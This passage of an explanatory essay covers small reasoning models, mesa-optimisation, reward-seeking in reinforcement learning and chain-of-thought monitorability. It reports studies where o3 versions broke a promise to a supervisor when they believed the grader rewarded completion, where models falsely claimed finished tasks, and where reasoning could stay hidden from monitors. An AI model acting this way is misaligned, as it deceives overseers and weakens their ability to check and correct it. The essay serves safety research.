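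Arithmetic suffered more than factual recall, although one would expect it to be preserved along with reasoning. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original up to 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

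Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many sums, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms rarely needed for other text, which would have low curvature for the same reason that memorised passages do. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. If it is the first, arithmetic needs some stored results, as long multiplication needs the products of single digits. If it is the second, low curvature is not a reliable sign of memorisation, and deleting whatever has low curvature will also delete skills. A calculator could make up for lost arithmetic, but it is less clear what else of this kind a core would lose, since the tests cover only some abilities.

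The edit provides only slight evidence that memory hinders reasoning. Some logic scores rose by up to 6% in relative terms, and the edited model corrected at least one mistake in evaluating a Boolean expression, but its perplexity on ordinary text worsened from 19.0 to 22.8. The edit also preserved roughly three-quarters or more of closed-book performance and made the model no smaller, so it did not produce a small reasoning model with little knowledge. Merullo and colleagues say only that their results might bear on whether developers can train smaller models that specialise in reasoning.

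### Scores of small models in mathematics and on facts

Developers have since trained such models. One is *VibeThinker-3B*, a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a small open model for programming and trained it on problems that each had several worked solutions written by stronger models. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science in turn, giving most weight to problems the model solved about half the time. Their use of stronger models as teachers fits Karpathy's view that large models have to come first.

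The table compares it with other open models on the 2026 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, the science questions that require both knowledge and reasoning. The figures for Beam and GLM 5.2 come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), and the others come from Xu and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3% | 70.2% |
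| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20B | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120B | 93.2% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 93.3% | 87.6% |
| Beam | 501B | 97.7% | 90.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 744B | 99.2% | 91.2% |

AIME has 30 questions, so VibeThinker-3B is only one or two questions behind the best of these models. In programming contests held in April and May 2026, too recent for most training data, it passed 123 of 128 problems on the first attempt, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. A 3-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be a better programmer than Claude Opus 4.6 overall, but the contests consisted of short, self-contained puzzles, the kind of work VibeThinker-3B was trained for.

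Xu and colleagues attribute VibeThinker-3B's lower GPQA score to the model being too small to store enough knowledge. They argue that reasoning compresses into a small set of reusable procedures, while broad knowledge needs parameters for every fact. The scores in the table fit this explanation only loosely. Qwen3.5-4B is hardly larger but scored six points higher on GPQA, and gpt-oss-20b has several times as many parameters but scored barely higher than VibeThinker-3B. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from VibeThinker-3B's training, which focused on mathematics and code.

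Extra computation at run time closed little of the gap. In one experiment, VibeThinker-3B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, then picked out five key claims in each solution and checked them. Each solution was a vote for its answer, weighted by the fifth power of the share of its claims that passed, so one failed claim cut the weight from 1 to 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The model chose the answer with the highest total weight. This removed half of its errors on AIME 2026 but only 9% of those on GPQA. However, it also removed only 18% of the errors on a set of olympiad-level problems, so difficulty may matter as well as missing knowledge.

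Closed-book questions about single facts separate reasoning from stored knowledge more clearly. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares models with between 0.75 and 10 billion parameters. Their scores ranged from 0% to 73% on the AIME 2026 math problems, but only from 1% to 5% on the factual questions of SimpleQA-Verified. Qwen3.5-4B had the highest AIME score and answered 4.8% of the factual questions correctly. Turning thinking on raised the AIME score of Logos, a Metis model with 10 billion parameters, from 7% to 68%, while its SimpleQA-Verified score stayed at about 4%.

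The same split appears in somewhat larger models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model answered 16.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly and the smaller one 6.7%, although they are only three points apart on AIME 2026. Developers choose their own settings, so small differences between reports mean little. For instance, *Think Twice* reports a score of 73% on AIME 2026 for Qwen3.5-4B, while Xu and colleagues report 84%. The factual gap between small and large models is much too wide for differences in settings to explain.

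### What a core might need to know

These scores show that a model can be very good at competition mathematics while knowing almost no obscure facts, but not that it reasons without knowledge. A contestant needs to know theorems and standard tricks, and 3 billion parameters at 2 bits each could hold 750 megabytes of them.

Goedecke's main objection starts from how people learn. They meet a technique in concrete examples, apply it many times, and only then use it more generally. The technique may continue to depend on those examples, so removing them would remove it too. The loss of arithmetic in Goodfire's experiment may be a case of this, and Engram's table of familiar phrases seemed to help reasoning more than recall. But logical reasoning in Goodfire's experiment survived the loss of nearly all recited text. A model may need examples to build a skill but not to use it. So far the evidence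 favours this for logic and does not settle the question for calculation.

He also suggests that good reasoning may need many parameters even without the facts. He cites research by Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large one also had patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If reasoning well means working with broad concepts, and these don't fit into a small model, then no choice of training data will produce a strong core. VibeThinker-3B is partial evidence against this, since olympiad problems are hard. But a mathematics problem defines its terms and has an answer that a program can check. Advising someone on a dispute with a landlord requires many loosely related concepts, and a high AIME score is weak evidence that 3 billion parameters are enough for that.

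The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a model must know enough to notice what it should look up. Mowshowitz predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong because knowledge is integral to thinking. He writes that a version of himself who was equally clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb".

Part of this difficulty is recognising ignorance when someone asks a direct question, which small models often do badly. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b gave a wrong answer 91% of the time and declined only about 2% of the questions. Training can help. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), one way of training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2b to check its own knowledge cut wrong answers from 58% to 34%. Right answers also fell, from 35% to 28%, because the model declined some questions it could have answered. If the model had a search engine, such a mistake would only lead to an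 unnecessary search. The remaining wrong answers are a bigger problem, because the model would give them without searching.

The other part is harder to train, because users sometimes don't ask about the fact that matters. Suppose a user taking simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, asks for breakfast ideas. Grapefruit can raise the drug to dangerous levels in the blood. A model that has never stored a link between food and medicines has no reason to search for one, and nothing in the request indicates that a fact is missing. Software could search before every answer, using the whole conversation as the query. But that adds a search to every request, and the results help only if the model recognizes which ones matter. Existing search agents start most of their queries from their own reasoning, and a core would have much less knowledge to guide that reasoning.

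Karpathy intends his basic curriculum to cover such cases. A core could keep the fact that some foods interact with some drugs, and look up which ones. This is a sensible reply, but nobody knows how large that curriculum has to be, so the necessary size of the core is also unknown. Karpathy himself says that his figure of a billion parameters is a guess.

### What would settle it

A direct test would train two models of the same size with the same computation, one on ordinary text and the other on text from which large models had removed obscure facts. Both training sets would need the same amount of worked reasoning, since the second model might otherwise improve just from extra practice. A closed-book test would confirm that the second model knew less. Both models would then attempt new problems in planning, law, unconventional programming and mathematics, with all the necessary information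 supplied. Equal scores would show that reasoning does not depend on the missing facts. A clearly higher score for the model that knew less would support Karpathy's stronger claim that memory hinders reasoning.

To test the argument from cost, they would shrink that model, give it search, and compare it with a much larger one on ordinary requests. Some of the requests would have to give no hint that a search is needed.

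VibeThinker-3B comes closest to the proposal in reasoning, though only in mathematics and contest programming. Xu and colleagues did not try to remove facts from its training, did not train it to search, and report no closed-book test of single facts. They say it does not match leading general models in breadth. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) comes closer to the proposal in personal computing. It describes a model built to run on a user's own device and tests it on web research. That model has 30 billion parameters, ten times as many as VibeThinker-3B and thirty times Karpathy's guess.

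## Whether varied tasks and larger budgets favour general problem-solving

The designers of a cognitive core would leave facts out on purpose, but training might also move a model from stored answers towards general problem-solving without anyone intending it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that this becomes more likely when the training tasks are varied and the trained model has plenty of time to run. At the time, developers typically used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Reasoning models now do much more computation at run time, and developers train them on a wide range of tasks.

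### Preparing answers in training or searching for them later

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimiser, because it searches for parameters that give a low loss. The trained network may simply apply rules that this search found. If the network itself runs such a search, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective is whichever one training produced, and this can differ from the one the programmers used.

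A chess program can choose a move by looking ahead from the current position, working through possible moves and replies, and picking the move that leads to the best outcome it finds. This is *direct optimisation*. In *amortised optimisation*, developers train a network on many positions with good moves, and the network then proposes a move for a new position in a single pass. The training takes a lot of computation, but it is spread over many quick answers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines the two. A trained network suggests promising moves, and a tree search examines them. A network that had learned to run such a search internally would be a mesa-optimiser, but AlphaZero's tree search does not make its network one, because programmers wrote the search by hand.

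Search gives no advantage on some tasks. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so training doesn't favour anything more elaborate. For a long maze, however, a general method for finding a path takes far fewer bits to store than the list of turns. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if training favours compact solutions strongly enough, it might find the general method even when the model is trained on only one maze.

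### A model of how to divide the effort

To show why variety matters, Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Picking one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. An environment contains N different tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits in total. The trained model supplies x bits of its own on each task while it runs, and it takes f(x) bits of training to produce a model that can do so. The rest of the training effort, P − f(x), goes into preparing answers and has to cover all N tasks. Training then settles on

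x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x, with P − f(x) ≥ 0.

Raising x slightly adds the same amount to every task, but it also takes f′(x) times that amount away from preparation, which costs each task f′(x)/N. The derivative is therefore 1 − f′(x)/N, and setting it to zero gives

f′(x*) = N.

This is a maximum if f gets steeper, so that each further bit of search ability takes more training than the last. With more tasks, each gets a smaller share of the preparation, and putting more training into search becomes worthwhile.

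Suppose P is 10,000 bits and f(x) = x². Then 2x* = N, so the best x is N/2, up to x = 100, where search ability takes up the whole training effort. The last column of the table shows the results when the model has only enough running time to supply 20 bits.

| Tasks (N) | Best x | Bits per task | Without search | With x limited to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 | 116 |
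| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 29.6 |

With ten tasks, search adds almost nothing to what preparation achieves. With a thousand, it multiplies the total by ten.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and two of its assumptions probably exaggerate the advantage of search. The first is that tasks are unrelated. A thousand programming exercises share many techniques, so an answer prepared for one helps with others, and the effective N is much smaller than a thousand. The second is that the training needed for search hardly depends on the environment. But a search has to list the available actions, predict their consequences and judge the results. The rules of chess supply the first two, while a language model advising on a dispute with a landlord needs knowledge for all three, so it still has to store knowledge even if its search method is general.

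### Limits on running time

Penalising slow answers during training, by contrast, favours working out useful rules in advance over leaving that work to the model at run time. A network that has to answer in one pass is an extreme case, because it can perform only as many steps in sequence as it has layers. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the ability to save intermediate results and return to them would relax this limit. They were discussing recurrent networks, but a chain of thought has the same effect, to an extent that depends on the reasoning budget.

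A small change to the toy model shows how variety and running time work together. Suppose that a general search method takes a fixed F bits of training and can then supply as many bits as the running time allows, up to x_max. Search does better than preparation alone if

(P − F)/N + x_max > P/N, or x_max > F/N.

If F is 2,000 bits and there are 100 tasks, the model must be able to supply more than 20 bits at run time. With 1,000 tasks, that threshold falls to 2 bits. More variety lowers the threshold, and a larger budget makes it easier to exceed.

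However, a larger budget may add few bits. A model that can only write complete answers and check them one by one gets at most log₂ k bits from k candidates. It needs about a million candidates for 20 bits, and another million for one more bit. Search is much faster if the model can recognise partial success. A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, 40 tries are enough. Longer reasoning should therefore favour search mainly on problems where a model can tell partway through whether it is getting closer, as it often can in mathematics and programming. When developers reward shorter reasoning to save computation, they make the model more likely to rely on prepared answers.

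### How the two kinds fail

A network that has only learned to propose chess moves depends on the positions it saw in training. In a very unusual position its move may be poor, and running the network again gives the same move. More training brings it closer to the pattern in its data, so its behaviour should stay fairly near what its developers have already observed. A program that searches can find a good move in a position nobody has reached before, and its moves improve when it has more time to search.

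But a deeper search also gets better at exploiting mistakes in its objective. If the program judges positions only by counting captured pieces, searching deeper will find more ways to capture pieces, even when doing so loses the game. Snell and colleagues' beam search failed in much the same way at larger budgets. Most practical systems guide their search with a learned judge, which is unreliable on the unfamiliar cases that search tends to find.

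Training can also fail to reveal that a program has learned the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behaviour in training would look the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a program with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the wrong place, whereas one that relied on memorised turns would more likely get lost. The main safety concern about mesa-optimisers is that their ability may carry over to new situations while the intended objective does not.

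### Why long reasoning is weak evidence of search

Several processes besides optimisation can produce a chain of thought thousands of words long. Long multiplication takes many steps but involves no choice between alternatives. Filler text helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts, although the text contained no plan. Much of gpt-oss-20b's longest reasoning only supported an early guess.

Even when a model tries out alternatives and drops the bad ones, its goal may come from the prompt. If asked to find the shortest route and then the cheapest one, it may search for each in turn without having an objective that lasts beyond the request. The 2019 argument about safety applies only if the model both searches and keeps an objective from one situation to the next.

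Behaviour alone can't settle either point. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure. They give a bottle cap as an example of something that isn't one, because it keeps water in very well without searching for anything. Researchers can get better evidence by changing what a model believes about a possible goal and checking whether its actions change accordingly.

### Strategies that spread across tasks

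Among strategies that could help in almost any reinforcement learning task, researchers have mostly studied *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward, and acts on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. For example, a model that decides against writing code to fool a test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, since its behaviour is exactly what the designers wanted.

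A strategy can spread in training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and success. The researchers trained a simple simulated policy in which a hidden quality of each action determined the reward, and a separate trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If no attempt ever shows the trait, the covariance is zero and selection cannot make the trait more common.

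Varied tasks favour general strategies because each narrow trick gets less practice. If a developer splits 100,000 attempts evenly across ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets practice in 10,000 attempts. With 10,000 environments, it gets practice in only ten. A strategy that works everywhere can get practice in all 100,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL* models this mathematically. In its model, each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or does not, both approaches improve with practice, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. In simulations, reward-seeking became dominant once there were enough different environments. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments this required, roughly following a power law.

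The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps on average and that skill at it carries over to other tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do, neither of which is certain. In a programming task, a model that knows what the grader rewards still has to write the program, so reasoning about reward may add little to its programming skill. *Physics of RL* also describes the opposite extreme, in which a model memorises a table of good actions for every training environment and never represents reward.

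Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on language models. Such measurements could help test the prediction in *Physics of RL* that variety favours reward-seeking. That prediction agrees with the P/N term in the 2019 model, since a fixed effort divided among more tasks leaves less for each. But the winning strategy does not have to be a search, because variety would also favour a habit of checking what the tests cover before writing any code.

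Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence from a leading model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the two preferences are reversed. The preferences need to conflict because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might reasonably infer that everyone else wants it too.

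Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. In an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues usually compare such rates by their odds, which here differed by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one.

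Tests of coding style showed a similar but smaller effect. The documents assigned preferences on harmless matters, such as single or double quotation marks, to the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to two of the other authorities, the choice between them changed comparatively little across versions. This makes it less likely that later versions simply responded more strongly to any new belief.

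These experiments show that later versions' actions depended more on what they believed the grader rewards, but they do not show an internal search. They also do not test the prediction about variety, because they compare less training with more, not uniform training with varied training. Højmark and colleagues tested mainly coding, and they add that a model may be reward-seeking in one setting and not in another. The result may not extend to other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji reports finding no such effect with the same method in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Differences in the two models' ability or training could explain the different results.

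The evidence is mixed on whether varied training produces general problem-solving. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* reports that reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks that combine familiar steps in unfamiliar ways, whereas models trained to imitate worked solutions often stay close to those solutions. Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, regard the growing number of training environments as brute force, which developers need because models still combine familiar skills poorly. If they are right, much of what varied training adds is a larger collection of separate skills. They propose getting generality from the software around the model instead, by splitting each new problem into calls that resemble ones the model has already practised.

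### Turning derivations back into stored answers

Developers can also move work from run time back into the parameters. In *distillation of reasoning*, they let a model reason at length, keep the answers, and train the same model or another one to give those answers directly. AlphaZero's network learned in this way from the moves its own search preferred. (Developers also use the word for training a small model on a larger one's written reasoning, as with the models made from DeepSeek-R1, but that leaves the derivation at run time.)

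In an early study with language models, *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu and colleagues at Meta had a model answer questions using several slow methods. They kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed, then trained the model on only the questions and final answers. This worked for methods such as rewording a question before answering it or removing irrelevant material from the prompt, but failed for chain of thought on grade-school mathematics.

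Such failures seem to depend partly on how the model is trained, since Bai and colleagues' model learned multiplication only when they removed the written steps gradually. Factual recall is easier to distil because it has few steps to remove. In 2026, Yang and colleagues got larger gains from training models directly than from prompting the same models to reason step by step.

Distillation should be hardest for tasks with long chains of steps, each depending on the one before, and inputs that rarely repeat. A single pass may have too few layers for such a chain, and memorising the results doesn't help with a new input. Zhu and colleagues' twelve-layer model, for example, failed on most of the longest arithmetic expressions. Storing conclusions can also fail to produce a general method, as Chaudhry and colleagues found when they added written-out deductions to the training text.

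### Reusing earlier solutions

A system can also save its past solutions as text without changing its parameters. Pan and Zhao (2025) tested how much computation this saves in *Can Past Experience Accelerate LLM Reasoning?* They took ten problems from MATH and made a series of 20 related questions from each. The questions in a series were identical, reworded, the same in structure but with different numbers, or related only by the knowledge they required. The system answered them in order, with access to its earlier questions and answers, and stopped working on each question once an answer scored above a threshold.

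Experience reduces computation because the system can stop as soon as it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the system needs 1/p attempts on average, so raising p from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the average from 5 to 2.5. Pan and Zhao prove more generally that if past solutions never make the answers worse, the expected amount of computation cannot rise.

The largest saving, 56%, came from questions with the same structure but different numbers, where only the way of solving the earlier question can be reused. Identical questions did not give the largest saving, perhaps because the system, unlike a plain lookup, still had to write and score at least one answer each time. Slightly under half of the combinations of method and similarity saved at least 10%.

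Pan and Zhao count sampled answers, search steps or generated tokens, depending on the method. They leave out the computation needed to read past solutions in the prompt or, in one variant, to train the model on them. When the solutions are long and the questions are short, the real reduction in computation could be considerably smaller.

### How often a question must recur

Storing an answer saves computation when the question recurs often enough to offset the computation used to store it. The formulas for training and generation from earlier sections give a rough estimate of how often that is. Suppose deriving an answer takes 2,000 tokens of thinking in a model with P parameters (P no longer stands for bits of optimisation). At 2 operations per parameter per token, that is 4,000P operations.

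Saving the solution as a 200-token note takes almost no computation, and reading it back takes about 400P operations. The note saves 3,600P each time the system uses it, so it reduces total computation from the first repeat if finding it takes little computation. Storing the answer in the parameters takes more computation. If the model must be trained on a 50-token statement of it 1,000 times, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models were to reach 2 bits per parameter, training takes 6 × 50 × 1,000 × P = 300,000P operations. The question must then come up 75 times for the savings to equal the training computation. With 100 presentations, 8 times would be enough, though the model would store facts less densely. The stored answer saves only 400P more per use than the note, so at 1,000 presentations it takes 750 uses to become the better choice.

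Few exact questions recur that often, but kinds of question do. Training on 10 million tokens of short answers to one kind of problem would take 60 million P operations. The model would save the same number over 15,000 questions if it could then skip the thinking on all of them. A popular service might receive that many in a day. The estimate assumes that the distilled answers are as good as the derived ones and that they stay correct. The first assumption is least likely to hold for problems with many dependent steps. If the right answer changes every month, the 75 uses have to occur within that month.

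## How much of a model's derivation overseers can read

Distillation saves computation by storing conclusions, but it also removes text that someone could have checked. When a model writes out why a patient's symptoms suggest a thyroid disorder, a doctor can check the steps for mistakes, but sees only the answer if the model recalls the diagnosis. Developers face the same problem when they use *monitors*, usually other models, to read a chain of thought for signs of cheating or harmful intent, because a monitor can find a plan there only if the model wrote it down.

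A model can derive an answer without writing the derivation down. Bai and colleagues' multiplication model ended up doing its intermediate work inside its forward passes, and its correct answers looked the same as answers from a memorised table. How much overseers can read therefore depends on how much of its working a model has to write down, and how much more it writes down without needing to.

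### Why long reasoning passes through text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) set out the main argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The argument concerns the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Within one pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. A layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. But a high layer's results can reach a low layer only as a written token, which the next pass processes starting from the first layer.

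Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A task with 600 steps, each depending on the one before, then takes at least ten passes, and the model has to carry its results from each pass to the next in text. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the model has to write many tokens if it has a lot of information to carry over.

Korbak and colleagues expect models' need to write out long reasoning to help with safety, because the most serious harms, such as sabotaging research or escaping to outside computers, probably require long planning. Models also tend to write out reasoning they could have done silently. This exposes some misbehaviour too, but it is less dependable because training could remove the tendency, for example by penalising long outputs.

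The argument shows that some information must pass through the text, but not that a reader can understand it. In principle, a model could give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because pretraining teaches a model to use words much as people do, but they warn that extensive reinforcement learning could make its language less ordinary. A model might also write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially if the model has stored the knowledge needed to carry them out.

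A chain of thought also does not have to reflect the computation behind it. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled more facts after repeating "Let me think.", a phrase that gives a monitor no information, and gpt-oss-20b wrote that it remembered reading an announcement that it had no access to. Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought is an incomplete record and recommend monitoring it alongside other safety methods.

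### Measuring what a monitor can tell

A monitor can be useful without a complete record of a model's derivation, as long as it can answer the questions that matter. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) therefore defines *monitorability* as how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour. The paper introduces 13 evaluations of three types.

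In *intervention* tests, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. In one, a model diagnoses a patient from a prompt that either includes or omits what the patient thinks the illness is. *Process* tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solutions, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the model's reasoning. *Outcome-property* tests check whether the monitor can detect behaviour that researchers can verify separately. For example, if a programming task is impossible and the model's code still passes every test, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect this.

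The score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can directly observe whether a hint caused a particular answer. Suppose a question has four options and the prompt says that a professor chose D. Without the hint, the model guesses and picks D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D 85% of the time. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the D answers. A monitor that flags at least that share gets the full detection score.

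Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Some of the clearest monitoring failures came from tasks where the model's tools were broken and it only had to claim that it had finished. Such a lie takes hardly any reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write much of it in the chain of thought.

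Reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was using did not seem to reduce monitorability much. In two large training runs, it rose at first and then mostly held steady, roughly following the length of the chain of thought.

### A smaller model that writes more

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research, also compares models of different sizes. The researchers pretrained a family of models over a hundredfold range of computation, making the larger ones deeper and wider. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming problems. They ran every model at many levels of reasoning effort and compared the models at settings where their average scores on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and a set of programming contests were equal.

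A smaller model that thinks for longer could nearly match a larger model that thinks briefly, a tradeoff that Snell and colleagues studied. A monitor could also learn more from the smaller model's reasoning, because a larger model does more computation per token and so can do more of the work before it writes anything.

The smaller model needs more computation in total to answer a question, and may take longer. OpenAI uses the term *monitorability tax* for both the extra computation and the small loss of capability that come with easier monitoring. The comparison does not show how large this tax is in general, because the researchers trained each model only once and one of the middle sizes was well off the trend. They also measured capability on the kinds of problem the models had trained on. The tax would probably be much higher for questions about obscure facts, which a smaller model is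 less likely to have stored.

### When training shapes the text

These results depend on developers not rewarding or penalizing the chain of thought during training. Rewarding only the final result doesn't directly train a model to make its reasoning look good. To test what happens otherwise, Guan and colleagues rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chain of thought became much shorter, and some of it later turned into single filler words such as "Weasel". They penalized a second model for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on tests. Its monitorability fell in only one of the 13 evaluations, and only slightly.

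Developers could also put such pressure on the text by accident. Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model's final answer to look good could change its reasoning too, because the same parameters usually produce both. If the model then mentioned its shortcuts less often but still took as many, anyone judging it by its text would think it had improved.

### Opaque serial depth

The argument that long reasoning must pass through text depends on how much a model can compute between one token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this as *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest run of step-by-step computation a model can do without passing through something readable. Counting this length in layers gives a simple way to compare designs.

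| Design | Layers of work between readable tokens |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, used once | 60 |
| 120 layers, used once | 120 |
| 60 layers, used twice | 120 |
| 60 layers, used eight times | 480 |
| 60 layers, with 1,000 steps of thought kept as internal states | 60,000 |

The last row describes designs such as Meta's COCONUT, which feeds the model's internal state back in as the next input instead of writing a word. An ordinary 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can also run 60,000 layers in sequence, but a reader can see the token it writes after every 60 layers.

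A looped model that runs 60 layers twice is as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers, so looping does not necessarily make a model more opaque. But it makes much deeper models easier to build.

Designs differ in what counts as a layer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth in basic operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. Adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, because many pairs can be added at the same time. A unit that multiplies four inputs by four parameters, adds the results and applies a simple function therefore has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Formally, a model's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Finding that circuit is impractical, so they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B at full text length.

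In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17).

L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in the internal state at each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. With L = 60, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling d roughly quadruples the number of parameters but raises the depth only to 5,160. Running the same layers twice adds no parameters and doubles the depth to 9,840.

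A developer can therefore add a lot of storage with hardly any extra room for hidden derivation, as in mixture-of-experts models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for one with 91 billion parameters in 28 layers, and the same automatic method gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has only 12 billion parameters. Looping a model's layers, by contrast, adds room for hidden derivation without adding storage.

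### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which intermediate steps count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over as many as 48 steps. If the drafts count as readable, DiffusionGemma is about 1.1 times as deep as Gemma 4 26B, a comparable ordinary model. If they do not, it could be nearly fifty times as deep, though it usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

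Sheffield and colleagues propose counting a token as readable if pretraining first taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, and nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. Under this rule, outsiders can work out the depth from the planned design and training methods before training starts.

The rule deliberately ignores what later training does to the text. Reasoning that becomes garbled during reinforcement learning still counts as readable, and so does reasoning that developers have penalised for its length or content. The measure can show that a model has little room to reason silently, but only tests like OpenAI's can show whether the text it writes is informative. The measure also counts a tiny calculation the same as a large one. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for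 DeepSeek-V4-Pro to this kind of flaw.

### Tasks done without writing anything

A more direct approach is to stop a model from writing its reasoning and see what it can still do. Researchers express the result as a *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Think Fast*, a set of such tests that Gould, Ward and colleagues published in June 2026, gave GPT-5.5 a horizon of 3 minutes, with a margin of error from under one minute to 62 minutes. From the trend since 2019, they forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, which implies a doubling time of a year or slightly more.

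GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, seems to have come close to the later figure within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested only competition mathematics and measured 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

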